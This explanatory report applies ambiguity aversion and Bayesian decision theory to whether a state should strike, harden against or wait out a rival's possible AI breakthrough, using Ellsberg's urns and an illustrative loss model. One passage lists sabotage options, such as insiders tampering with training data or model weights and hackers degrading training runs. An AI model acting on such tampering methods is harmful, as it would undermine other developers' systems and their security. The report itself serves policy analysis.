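# Ambiguity aversion and preventive action against a possible AI breakthrough

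## The decision and the uncertainty in it

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known odds over otherwise similar options with unknown odds. Economists have studied it since the early 1960s, first through bets on coloured balls and later in insurance, medicine and climate policy. It may also bear on a decision governments could face about artificial intelligence (AI). A state might suspect that a rival will soon build transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and the balance of power on a very large scale. In this report, a breakthrough means that the rival succeeds within the period the decision covers. The state could attack the rival's programme, prepare to live with its success, or do nothing for now. Its evidence is consistent with many different probabilities of a breakthrough, and it is unclear whether this ambiguity is a reason to act early or to hold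 back.

Public reports on the United States and China give some idea of what such evidence looks like. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Four days later China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Both figures could be right, because one measures time and the other performance. Both could also miss the systems that matter. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, interviewed for The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, pointed out that China operates models it has not made public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

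The gap between two countries is a poor guide to how close either is to a breakthrough. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes doubts that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks) as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is. He also allows that AGI's arrival may be neither a discrete event nor observable. Beijing faces the same uncertainty about American laboratories, and it has more cause to worry if Sullivan is right about who leads.

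### Acting first, and the alternatives

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy describes prevention as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power. Pre-emption is a response to an attack that a state believes is imminent, and its aim is to gain the advantage of moving first. A state acting preventively wants war soon because it fears a later war on worse terms, while a state acting pre-emptively does not want war but sees no way to avoid it.

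Action against an AI programme would nearly always be preventive in this sense. Training a powerful model is not an attack, and the harm a rival fears is some way off and depends on how the owner would use the model. Levy reserves the term for military force and treats covert action as a different strategy with the same aim. Here, *preventive action* means any action taken now to stop or delay a future shift in power, from sabotage to war. This wider definition suits AI because most of the options people discuss fall short of a military strike.

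Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arrange the hostile options as a ladder that starts with espionage. Above it is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or on nearby power plants, then physical strikes on datacentres, then wider hostilities against targets that may have nothing to do with AI. The three think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Each step is harder to carry out anonymously, and presumably harder for the victim to ignore.

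Other options are not on the ladder. A state can also limit exports of advanced chips and other technology, open a diplomatic channel, improve its means of tracking the rival's progress, and spend on reducing the damage that a breakthrough would do (*hardening*). CNAS recommends a mixture of these to Washington, including programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society, alongside an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. A government that discusses only whether to strike or do nothing therefore ignores many of its options.

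Levy argues that the value of a limited strike depends on how likely and how damaging the adversary's retaliation would be, whether the strike degrades the adversary's capabilities, and how long rebuilding would take. If the adversary can rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. But Levy holds that inaction is also a gamble, because a declining state does not know how far it will decline or what its rival will do with its new strength.

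### Two bets with coloured balls

A choice involves *risk* when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with a fair die, and *ambiguity* when the evidence does not settle on one probability. In 1921 Frank Knight contrasted measurable risks with unmeasurable uncertainties, and economists often trace the distinction to him. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) explains that Knight was making a narrower point about whether objective odds exist, and that he assumed people without them would form an estimate and then treat it like any other probability.

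Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought that many people would not do this. His 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes two urns of 100 balls. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A person wins $100 for drawing the colour they bet on. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But most would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether the colour is red or black.

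No single probability of red in Urn I fits those choices. Preferring red from Urn II, where the chance is one half, implies that the chance of red in Urn I is below one half. Preferring black from Urn II implies the same about black in Urn I. But the two chances in Urn I must add up to 1, so they cannot both be below one half.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The bets come in two pairs.

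| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually choose I over II and IV over III. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the chances of red, black and yellow, the first choice means *r* > *b*. The second means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. This contradiction does not depend on the size of the prize or on any particular guess about the urn. The choices also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a choice between two options should not depend on a case in which both pay the same. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow, so yellow should not affect either choice.

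People choose bets I and IV because they know the odds. Bet I has exactly a one-third chance of winning, while the chance for bet II could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Bet IV has exactly a two-thirds chance, while the chance for bet III could be anywhere from one third to one.

The statistician Howard Raiffa gave what Machina and Siniscalchi treat as the standard argument against these choices. If a fair coin decides between bets I and IV, exactly one of the two bets pays whichever ball is drawn, so the package is an even chance of $100. The same is true if the coin decides between II and III. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should therefore prefer the first package to the second, even though the packages are identical. The argument is strong, but it doesn't persuade everyone. Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage when last tested, kept their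 choices after working through the conflict with the axioms. He claimed only that they were consistent and that it would be rash to call them irrational, not that he had shown they were right.

Many of the people Ellsberg questioned would still bet on red from Urn II if it held 49 red balls and 51 black, but they would switch to the unknown urn if the odds got bad enough. Seeing a sample of two red and two black balls from Urn I made them only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. Later experiments mostly found the same preference. In the studies Machina and Siniscalchi review, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives showed the same overall pattern as students. However, the effect shrank substantially when people priced each bet separately instead of comparing bets side by side, which is a reason for some caution about how deep the preference goes.

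### Ambiguity in the case of a rival

Ellsberg defined ambiguity as a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. A question can therefore remain highly ambiguous despite plentiful information if the sources conflict. His examples of things likely to look ambiguous included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A rival's AI programme involves both. More reports like those in The Harvard Crimson and China Daily would add information without necessarily reducing the ambiguity.

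A state in this position might rule out some probabilities. It might be confident that the chance of a breakthrough is not 90 percent, just as a person looking at the single urn knows that the chance of black is at most two thirds. The probability assignments that the state still treats as plausible make up its *set of priors*.

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion. A risk-averse person takes a certain $50 over a coin toss for $100, even though the odds of the toss are known exactly. Risk aversion can't explain choices among Ellsberg's bets, because each one pays either $100 or nothing. However much a person values the money, the bets differ only in the chance of winning. Expected utility, the standard theory, handles risk aversion by adjusting the value it puts on each outcome, then averages those values with one set of probabilities. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision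 Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025), a paper linking decision theory to machine learning, accordingly describes the theory as neutral towards ambiguity. A government could be bold when the odds are known and still avoid a decision because it distrusts its own estimates, or the reverse.

Most of these experiments concern winnings, but a state facing a rival's breakthrough is choosing among losses, where the evidence is more mixed. Machina and Siniscalchi report that Barbara Kahn and Rakesh Sarin found in 1988 that people disliked ambiguity when a loss was unlikely but welcomed it when a loss was very likely. Later work put this switch at a probability of about one half. If officials behave like these subjects, ambiguity should trouble them most when the chance of disaster is unclear but modest.

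### A running example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real country. Let *p* be the chance of a breakthrough and *q* the chance that a strike on the rival's programme escalates into a serious conflict. The state has three options, and the table gives the expected loss from each. The losses already account for the state's attitude to risk, so a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as a loss of 10.

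| Option | Expected loss | Where the numbers come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 100*p* | A breakthrough costs 100 |
| Strike | 10 + 100*q* + 50*p* | The strike costs 10, escalation costs 100, and the chance of a breakthrough halves |
| Harden | 5 + 60*p* | Preparation costs 5 and cuts the damage of a breakthrough from 100 to 60 |

The state has a best estimate of each probability and a range that it cannot rule out.

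| Probability | Best estimate | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakthrough, *p* | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Escalation after a strike, *q* | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.25 |

Both ranges stretch much further above the best estimate than below it. The top of the range for *p* is twenty times the bottom.

The example simplifies the decision. It fixes the loss from a breakthrough at 100, whereas CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. It reduces Levy's question about rebuilding to the assumption that a strike halves the chance of a breakthrough within the period. It also includes only one decision by one state, so that state cannot reconsider next year and its rival cannot anticipate the strike.

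In each of Ellsberg's pairs, however, an ambiguity-averse person can take a bet with known odds, and none of the three options here offers that. A rise of 0.10 in *p* adds 10 to the loss from waiting, 6 to the loss from hardening and 5 to the loss from striking. A rise of 0.10 in *q* adds 10 to the loss from striking and nothing to the others. Striking therefore makes the state less exposed to its ignorance about the rival's technology but more exposed to its ignorance about how the rival would react. A state that wants to avoid the unknown must first decide which of these unknowns to avoid.

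Ellsberg expected that caution about doubtful estimates would often lead people to stay with what they were already doing, because the odds of a familiar course seem better known. He added that this confidence may be self-deceptive. That warning applies here because waiting is a familiar policy, but its result depends entirely on *p*. Caution can also support either acting or waiting, as a climate study by Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, found. They simulated decision-makers who agreed on the science, the degree of ambiguity, attitudes to risk and the weight of the future. Those who judged each policy by its worst plausible probabilities favoured immediate action. Those who would leave the status quo only for a policy that was better under every plausible probability preferred business as usual.

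Two advisers could split in the same way even if they accepted every number in the tables above and agreed on the best estimates, 0.15 and 0.05. They would differ only over whether the width of the ranges around those estimates is itself a reason to strike or to wait.

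## What is known about how close a rival is

In the running example, the chance of a breakthrough, *p*, could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.40. A real government could easily end up with a range that wide, because its worry about a rival rests on four judgements: that transformative AI is near, that the rival can reach it within the period, that the government would miss the signs until it was too late to respond, and that the rival would gain an advantage nobody else could undo.

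*p* depends only on how near transformative AI is and on the rival's ability to reach it. Late warning and a lasting advantage affect the loss from a breakthrough, which the example fixes at 100.

### Whether transformative AI is near

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Two days later the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He was speaking in a debate that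 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. Minimal AGI is presumably a lower bar than Hassabis's and might arrive without much effect on the balance of power, whereas Erdil's intelligence explosion would almost certainly change it substantially. A government worried about transformative AI needs a probability for something in between, which neither Legg nor Erdil was estimating.

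Forecasts of AGI also vary with the method used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review of the main approaches, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reported that prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, while some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Small changes in how a question describes the same event can move the answers by ten to 15 years.

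The 2047 figure probably deserves the least weight. The researchers were surveyed in 2023, before the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering), and their median was already 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from every method had moved in the same direction, and they treat this as a stronger signal than any single date. The shared shift is some evidence, though forecasters who read one another's work are not fully independent.

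Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Past performance cannot yet show who is right, because too few AGI forecasts have reached their target dates to build a track record like a weather forecaster's.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), question how much the arrival date matters. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a rival could have a very capable system for years before its economy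 or army looked much different.

Their argument seems strongest for economic growth, which requires firms and workers to reorganise. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which a small group can carry out. In April 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, not years, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A government could accept both views and conclude that its networks are in near-term danger but its place in the world is not.

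### How far behind the rival is

Published comparisons disagree on whether there is a clear leader between the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford researchers judged in the university's 2026 AI Index that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026.

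One month after that measurement, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year. That average is several times Stanford's figure for March, and much of the difference must come from which tests the analysts chose and how they combined them.

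The size of the gap again depended on the test used when Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one ranking of front-end coding, which covers the parts of websites that users see, and Axios judged that it had nearly erased the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. A state worried about its security should probably care more about the hacking result than about the coding ranking.

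As Perez warned, these figures leave out models that China has not made public. Anonymous sources told reporters in November 2026 that the Chinese company Z.AI was behind schedule on a model of about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Foreign intelligence services may know more about such projects than the public does.

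Benchmarks also don't measure how much computing power each side has to run its models. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) correctly predicted that Chinese models would come close to American ones on benchmarks, but argued that the larger American advantage lay in owning far more chips, and more advanced ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. If both sides' models are equally good, the side with more chips can run more experiments and more AI agents.

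Chinese developers have made some of their progress through *distillation*, which here means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's October releases benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers estimated that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost access to American models entirely, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing.

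The lag therefore depends partly on what American companies and officials do. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that depends heavily on copying would slow down too, but one with strong methods of its own might overtake them.

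A new method could also make any estimate based on past lags unreliable. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A developer eight points behind would need 16 months to close that gap at the slower pace but about seven at the faster one. Laboratories with few chips have a strong incentive to look for methods that use them more efficiently. If one of them found an advance of that size and kept it secret, last year's gap would be no guide to how close it was.

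A lag can be turned into a probability with some extra assumptions. Suppose the leader reaches transformative AI within a two-year period, with every month equally likely, and the rival matches it *L* months later. The probability that the rival gets there within the period is then (24 − *L*)/24. Epoch AI's shortest, average and longest lags give about 0.83, 0.71 and 0.42. A government that thinks the rival lacks the chips for the last step, or isn't really trying, would put the probability much lower. Beijing's calculation is different if the United States leads, because the US chance of reaching transformative AI is close to 1 once the technology is near. Nearly all of Beijing's uncertainty about *p* is then about the technology.

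### Whether anyone outside would notice

There are good reasons to expect some warning. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, argues that even a rapid acceleration would probably take months or years, long enough for a rival to detect it. Delaney is mostly concerned with China watching the United States, where laboratory security is probably too weak to keep out Chinese spies. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) of the Hoover Institution suggest that, because research is open, people are less likely to be surprised by the emergence of a technology than by its uses. China's habit of publishing model weights also makes surprise less likely, because anyone can run and test the models.

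A rival could also advance suddenly, perhaps through a large algorithmic advance. Delaney thinks this would be surprising given fairly steady progress so far. Reasoning models make it somewhat less surprising, since that one new approach more than doubled the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index. The public learned of that method because OpenAI released products that used it. A government-backed laboratory that believed it had found something decisive would have strong reasons not to release it.

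Sarma and colleagues at RAND regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator of rapid gains. Laboratories can measure this internally, but outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signals, which the team considers far less reliable. A foreign government might see a new datacentre by satellite and not know whether the AI agents running there were doing the work of ten researchers or ten thousand.

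A state can also have the information and misread it. Langan Riekhof and Lin list four common causes of strategic surprise: the rival deceives, observers dismiss warning signs because they assume the event cannot happen, leaders are busy with current events, and agencies fail to put their fragments of information together. Only deception requires skill from the rival. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 shocked officials in Washington mainly because they had assumed that China could not build competitive AI at scale. American intelligence had similarly expected the first Soviet atomic bomb at least five years later than it came.

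Delaney sees a similar danger in Beijing, where influential people are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. They might follow American progress closely and still not believe what it implies. There may also be no clear moment to notice, because a country can increase its computing power and the size of its training runs in small steps.

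A government can also overestimate how close a rival is. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that early reports of a scientific breakthrough are hard to distinguish from mistakes, and that many turn out to be hype. A government determined not to miss the signs of a breakthrough will sometimes see them where there are none, and if it is considering a strike, that mistake could be worse than missing real ones.

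### Whether the advantage would be decisive

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The argument for expecting one is that if AI can do the research that improves AI, a small lead can grow quickly. Delaney notes that there is still enormous room to improve chips and algorithms. The leader could then disrupt other countries' AI programmes, pull ahead economically, and use its wealth and new weapons to gain military dominance.

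Nuclear weapons are an obstacle because, to be safe from retaliation, the leader would have to disable nearly all of an opponent's arsenal before the opponent realised what was happening. Delaney thinks this would be very hard even for an early superintelligence. A country can keep its nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks, and more speculative attacks, such as using tiny drones to block missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

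The lead might also never grow very large. If progress is fairly slow, or if the follower can steal model weights late in the process, the follower stays close enough to prevent domination. But a follower with fewer chips might fall behind even with identical models. The leader might also fail to turn its AI into power, as CNAS warns, or find that other methods cost less.

Even a decisive advantage would not necessarily lead to conquest. Delaney distinguishes a state that could defeat any opponent from one that could do so with negligible losses. The first might still leave its rival alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from rapid growth and expose its cities to any surviving warheads. Delaney still sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence, though that expectation could be wrong.

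The nuclear argument covers only part of the danger. CNAS lists five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they do little to stop a rival from growing much faster or winning over other countries. They also don't help if the rival loses control of its AI, which could harm both states without giving either an advantage. A government can therefore doubt that a breakthrough would let a rival dominate it and still expect serious losses.

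### Multiplying the judgements

Small disagreements about each of the four conditions can produce a large disagreement about whether all four hold. Suppose one adviser gives each condition a 40 percent chance and another gives each 60 percent. Neither would think the other unreasonable on any single condition, but the first adviser's chance that all four hold is 2.6 percent and the second's is 13 percent, five times as high.

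The ranges in the next table are illustrative and loosely based on the evidence above. Each number applies only if the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI arrives within the period | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The rival also builds it within the period | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Chance of a breakthrough, *p*** | **0.02** | **0.15** | **0.40** |
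| The state notices too late to respond | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The rival gains a decisive advantage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **Chance that all four hold** | **0.0004** | **0.018** | **0.12** |

The values for *p* come from the running example. The chance of the full disaster ranges from one in 2,500 to about one in eight, a 300-fold difference, even though the values for the four conditions lie between 0.10 and 0.80. This range doesn't cover every serious loss, since a breakthrough that everyone saw coming could still do great damage.

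Reaching either end of that range requires leaning the same way on every question, which people tend to do. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy circles adopted three ideas together after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. An official who accepted all three would be near the top of the table, and one who rejected all three would be near the bottom.

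It makes some sense to assume late warning and a decisive advantage together, because sudden progress would make both more likely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a sudden jump. If it happens, the state notices too late with probability 0.8 and the advantage is decisive with probability 0.7. If progress is gradual, both probabilities are 0.2. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of late warning is 0.38 and the chance of a decisive advantage is 0.35. Multiplying these averages gives 0.13, but the true chance of both is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.20. Delaney treats three estimates of 70, 60 and 60 percent as largely independent and multiplies them to get about 25 percent for a related question, whether threats of sabotage would slow AI development. Shifting all three estimates by 15 points in the same direction would change the answer to 11 percent or 48 percent.

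Other connections lower the product. A rival that keeps up by distilling American models is likely to reach transformative AI soon after the Americans do, but for the same reason it is unlikely to dominate them. Its methods are also fairly visible. The News International reported that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. A rival that reaches transformative AI first would need methods or computing power of its own, and the published gap figures are least informative about that possibility.

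The multiplication also assumes that analysts know which events to include. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main difficulty with frontier AI risk is that analysts cannot list all the possible events, and a probability loses much of its meaning when nobody can describe the outcomes it covers. Under ordinary ambiguity, people can list the events but not their odds. Someone facing Ellsberg's urn, for example, knows that every ball is red, black or yellow.

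Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, with scenarios such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to curb overreaction as well as complacency, because implausible steps are easier to spot in a detailed story. They accept that it would not remove the deep ambiguity.

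Their objection applies to some estimates in the table more than others. Whether a rival will build a certain kind of system within two years is a fairly definite question, even if the answer is very uncertain. But "a decisive advantage" covers weapons and strategies that nobody has thought of yet, so the range of 0.10 to 0.50 is a guess about unknown possibilities.

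## Acting on one best-estimate probability

A government can accept that its figure for *p* is partly a guess and still act on it. The standard method is Bayesian expected utility. The government assigns a probability (its *prior*) to each relevant uncertain event and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It then calculates the probability-weighted average loss from each option and picks the option with the smallest.

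In the running example, the best estimates are *p* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.05. Waiting has an expected loss of 100 × 0.15 = 15, and a strike has an expected loss of 10 + 100 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.15 = 22.5. The government hardens because hardening has the lowest expected loss, 5 + 60 × 0.15 = 14, though waiting is only slightly worse.

A strike beats waiting if 10 + 100*q* + 50*p* is less than 100*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.2 + 2*q*. At the best estimate of *q*, the chance of a breakthrough would have to exceed 0.30, twice the best estimate of *p*. If *q*, the chance of escalation, is 0.10 or more, no plausible value of *p* makes a strike better than waiting.

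A strike is harder to justify against hardening than against waiting. It beats hardening only if *p* > 0.5 + 10*q*, or 0.70 even at the lowest plausible value of *q*. Hardening beats waiting once *p* passes 0.125. The best option is therefore either waiting or hardening for all plausible values of *p* and *q*. That result depends on the invented figures, especially the assumption that 5 units of preparation remove 40 percent of the damage. A government with no good way to harden would have to choose between a strike and waiting.

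New evidence can change the estimate considerably. Suppose satellites show a huge new datacentre, and analysts think such a site is three times as likely if the rival is heading for a breakthrough as if it is not. The odds rise from 15:85 to 45:85, so *p* becomes about 0.35. A strike (32.3) is now better than waiting (34.6), but hardening (25.8) is the best of the three. The government might want to gather more evidence before acting, which is a separate calculation.

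### Why only the average counts

Suppose one government is confident that *p* is 15 percent. Another trusts two intelligence teams equally, and one puts *p* at 5 percent and the other at 25 percent.

| Option | Loss if *p* = 0.05 | Loss if *p* = 0.25 | Average of the two | Loss if *p* = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 5 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Strike | 17.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Harden | 8 | 20 | 14 | 14 |

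The last two columns are identical, so both governments harden. Under this rule, ambiguity by itself is not a reason to strike or to hold back. Any other spread of opinion that averages 0.15 would give the same result, because each loss increases linearly with *p*.

Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, show that a policymaker who treats doubt about which model is right like the roll of a fair die chooses as if there were only one model, the weighted average of them all. In one of their examples, 11 climate models put warming at anywhere from 1.0 to 2.1 degrees per trillion tonnes of carbon, and a policymaker who gives them equal weight acts on their average. Berger and Marinacci see no reason why people must feel the same about both kinds of uncertainty, and they cite experiments in which policymakers disliked doubt about the model more than known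 odds.

The width of a range can still matter by moving the mean. People often use "best estimate" for the single most likely value, but the rule needs the mean. Because both ranges in the running example are lopsided, a government that thought every value in each range equally likely would have means of 0.21 for *p* and 0.135 for *q*, well above its best estimates. The expected loss would then be 21 from waiting, 34 from a strike and 17.6 from hardening. Accounting for the doubt makes the strike look worse compared with waiting here, because doubt about escalation raises the expected loss from a strike by more than doubt about the rival's technology raises the expected loss from waiting.

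Acting only on the most likely story is a related mistake. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) imagines an American senator with three advisers before the Iraq war of 2003. The first says that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and will probably use them, the second that he has them but can be deterred, and the third that he has none and others can stop him from getting any. The senator gives these views probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most credible adviser favours war, but there is a 60 percent chance that peace is the better choice, so Rendall thinks the senator should vote against war. In the running example, the most likely story is that no breakthrough happens, and a government that planned only for that would wait, even though hardening is slightly better on average.

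### The argument from consistency

The best-known defence of using one probability for each event, which might seem like false precision, is a theorem that Savage published in 1954. He proved that if a person can rank all the available options, and the ranking obeys a few conditions, including the sure-thing principle, then the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with one probability for each event. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that it is not, but even they regard the theorem as the most compelling derivation of expected utility maximisation.

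Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, defend acting on one best-estimate probability by showing what happens to people who don't. In their example, a person can pay a small fee to receive $100 if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls is yellow. Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the person bets on red or black.

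By then any fee is already spent and yellow has been ruled out, so the person faces the same choice between red and black whether or not they paid. But someone who keeps the usual Ellsberg preferences must bet on red if they didn't pay (bet I over bet II) and on black if they did (bet IV over bet III), so their bet depends on a sunk cost.

The person could instead make a new choice after the announcement. Red would then look safer, since the urn certainly contains 30 red balls and may contain no black ones. A person who had paid the fee would end up with bet III, which they had ranked below bet IV. Anyone who foresaw this would prefer not to hear the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it irrational to avoid free information, and the habit would be alarming in a government that needs to monitor a rival.

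This is a stronger challenge than asking people to reconsider the original bets, which Ellsberg's subjects often did without changing their minds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analysed, but they want the analysis to include later choices.

They also accept that wariness of unknown odds makes sense when an opponent can manipulate them, and they suspect that people in experiments carry this habit over to urns that nobody is manipulating. A rival state can hide its progress and decide how to retaliate, so its programme is much closer to the case of an opponent who can manipulate the odds than to the urn. A Bayesian would still use one probability for each event, but would estimate it with the rival's motives in mind.

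### Choosing a number that nobody can justify

Consistency does not make a belief reasonable. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless. Bayes' rule can never raise the zero probability this person assigns to smoking being harmful, so they can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while ignoring the medical evidence. An official who was certain that a rival could not build competitive AI could likewise satisfy the axioms while ignoring all evidence to the contrary.

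Gilboa and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the decision here. The American administration must decide whether to go to war with a country that it suspects of making nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the country's technology and intentions, and nobody can justify a particular probability that it will have working weapons within a year. If the best decision at 90 percent differs from the best decision at 20 percent, Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pick 90 percent and act as though it were known. The administration would then be going to war because of a number it had chosen only to satisfy the axioms.

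They describe two usual responses. The administration could treat peace as the default and abandon it only for good reasons, or it could plan for the worst case. They admit that a default can be mere status quo bias and that worst-case planning violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice, only some choices that are more rational than others.

Critics also doubt that Savage's axioms are as compelling for decisions about war as for bets on draws from an urn. His method requires the decision-maker to imagine states of the world that specify the outcome of every option, although only one option will be taken. A government that strikes will never learn whether the rival would have succeeded if left alone, so it can hardly check its prior afterwards. With few comparable cases, it also cannot build up a record of good or bad judgement.

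In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. But a government that refuses to name a probability still has to act. If it waits when it could have hardened, it is acting as though *p* were below 0.125. Defaulting to peace is also a bet, and stating the probability at least lets people who might disagree see that bet.

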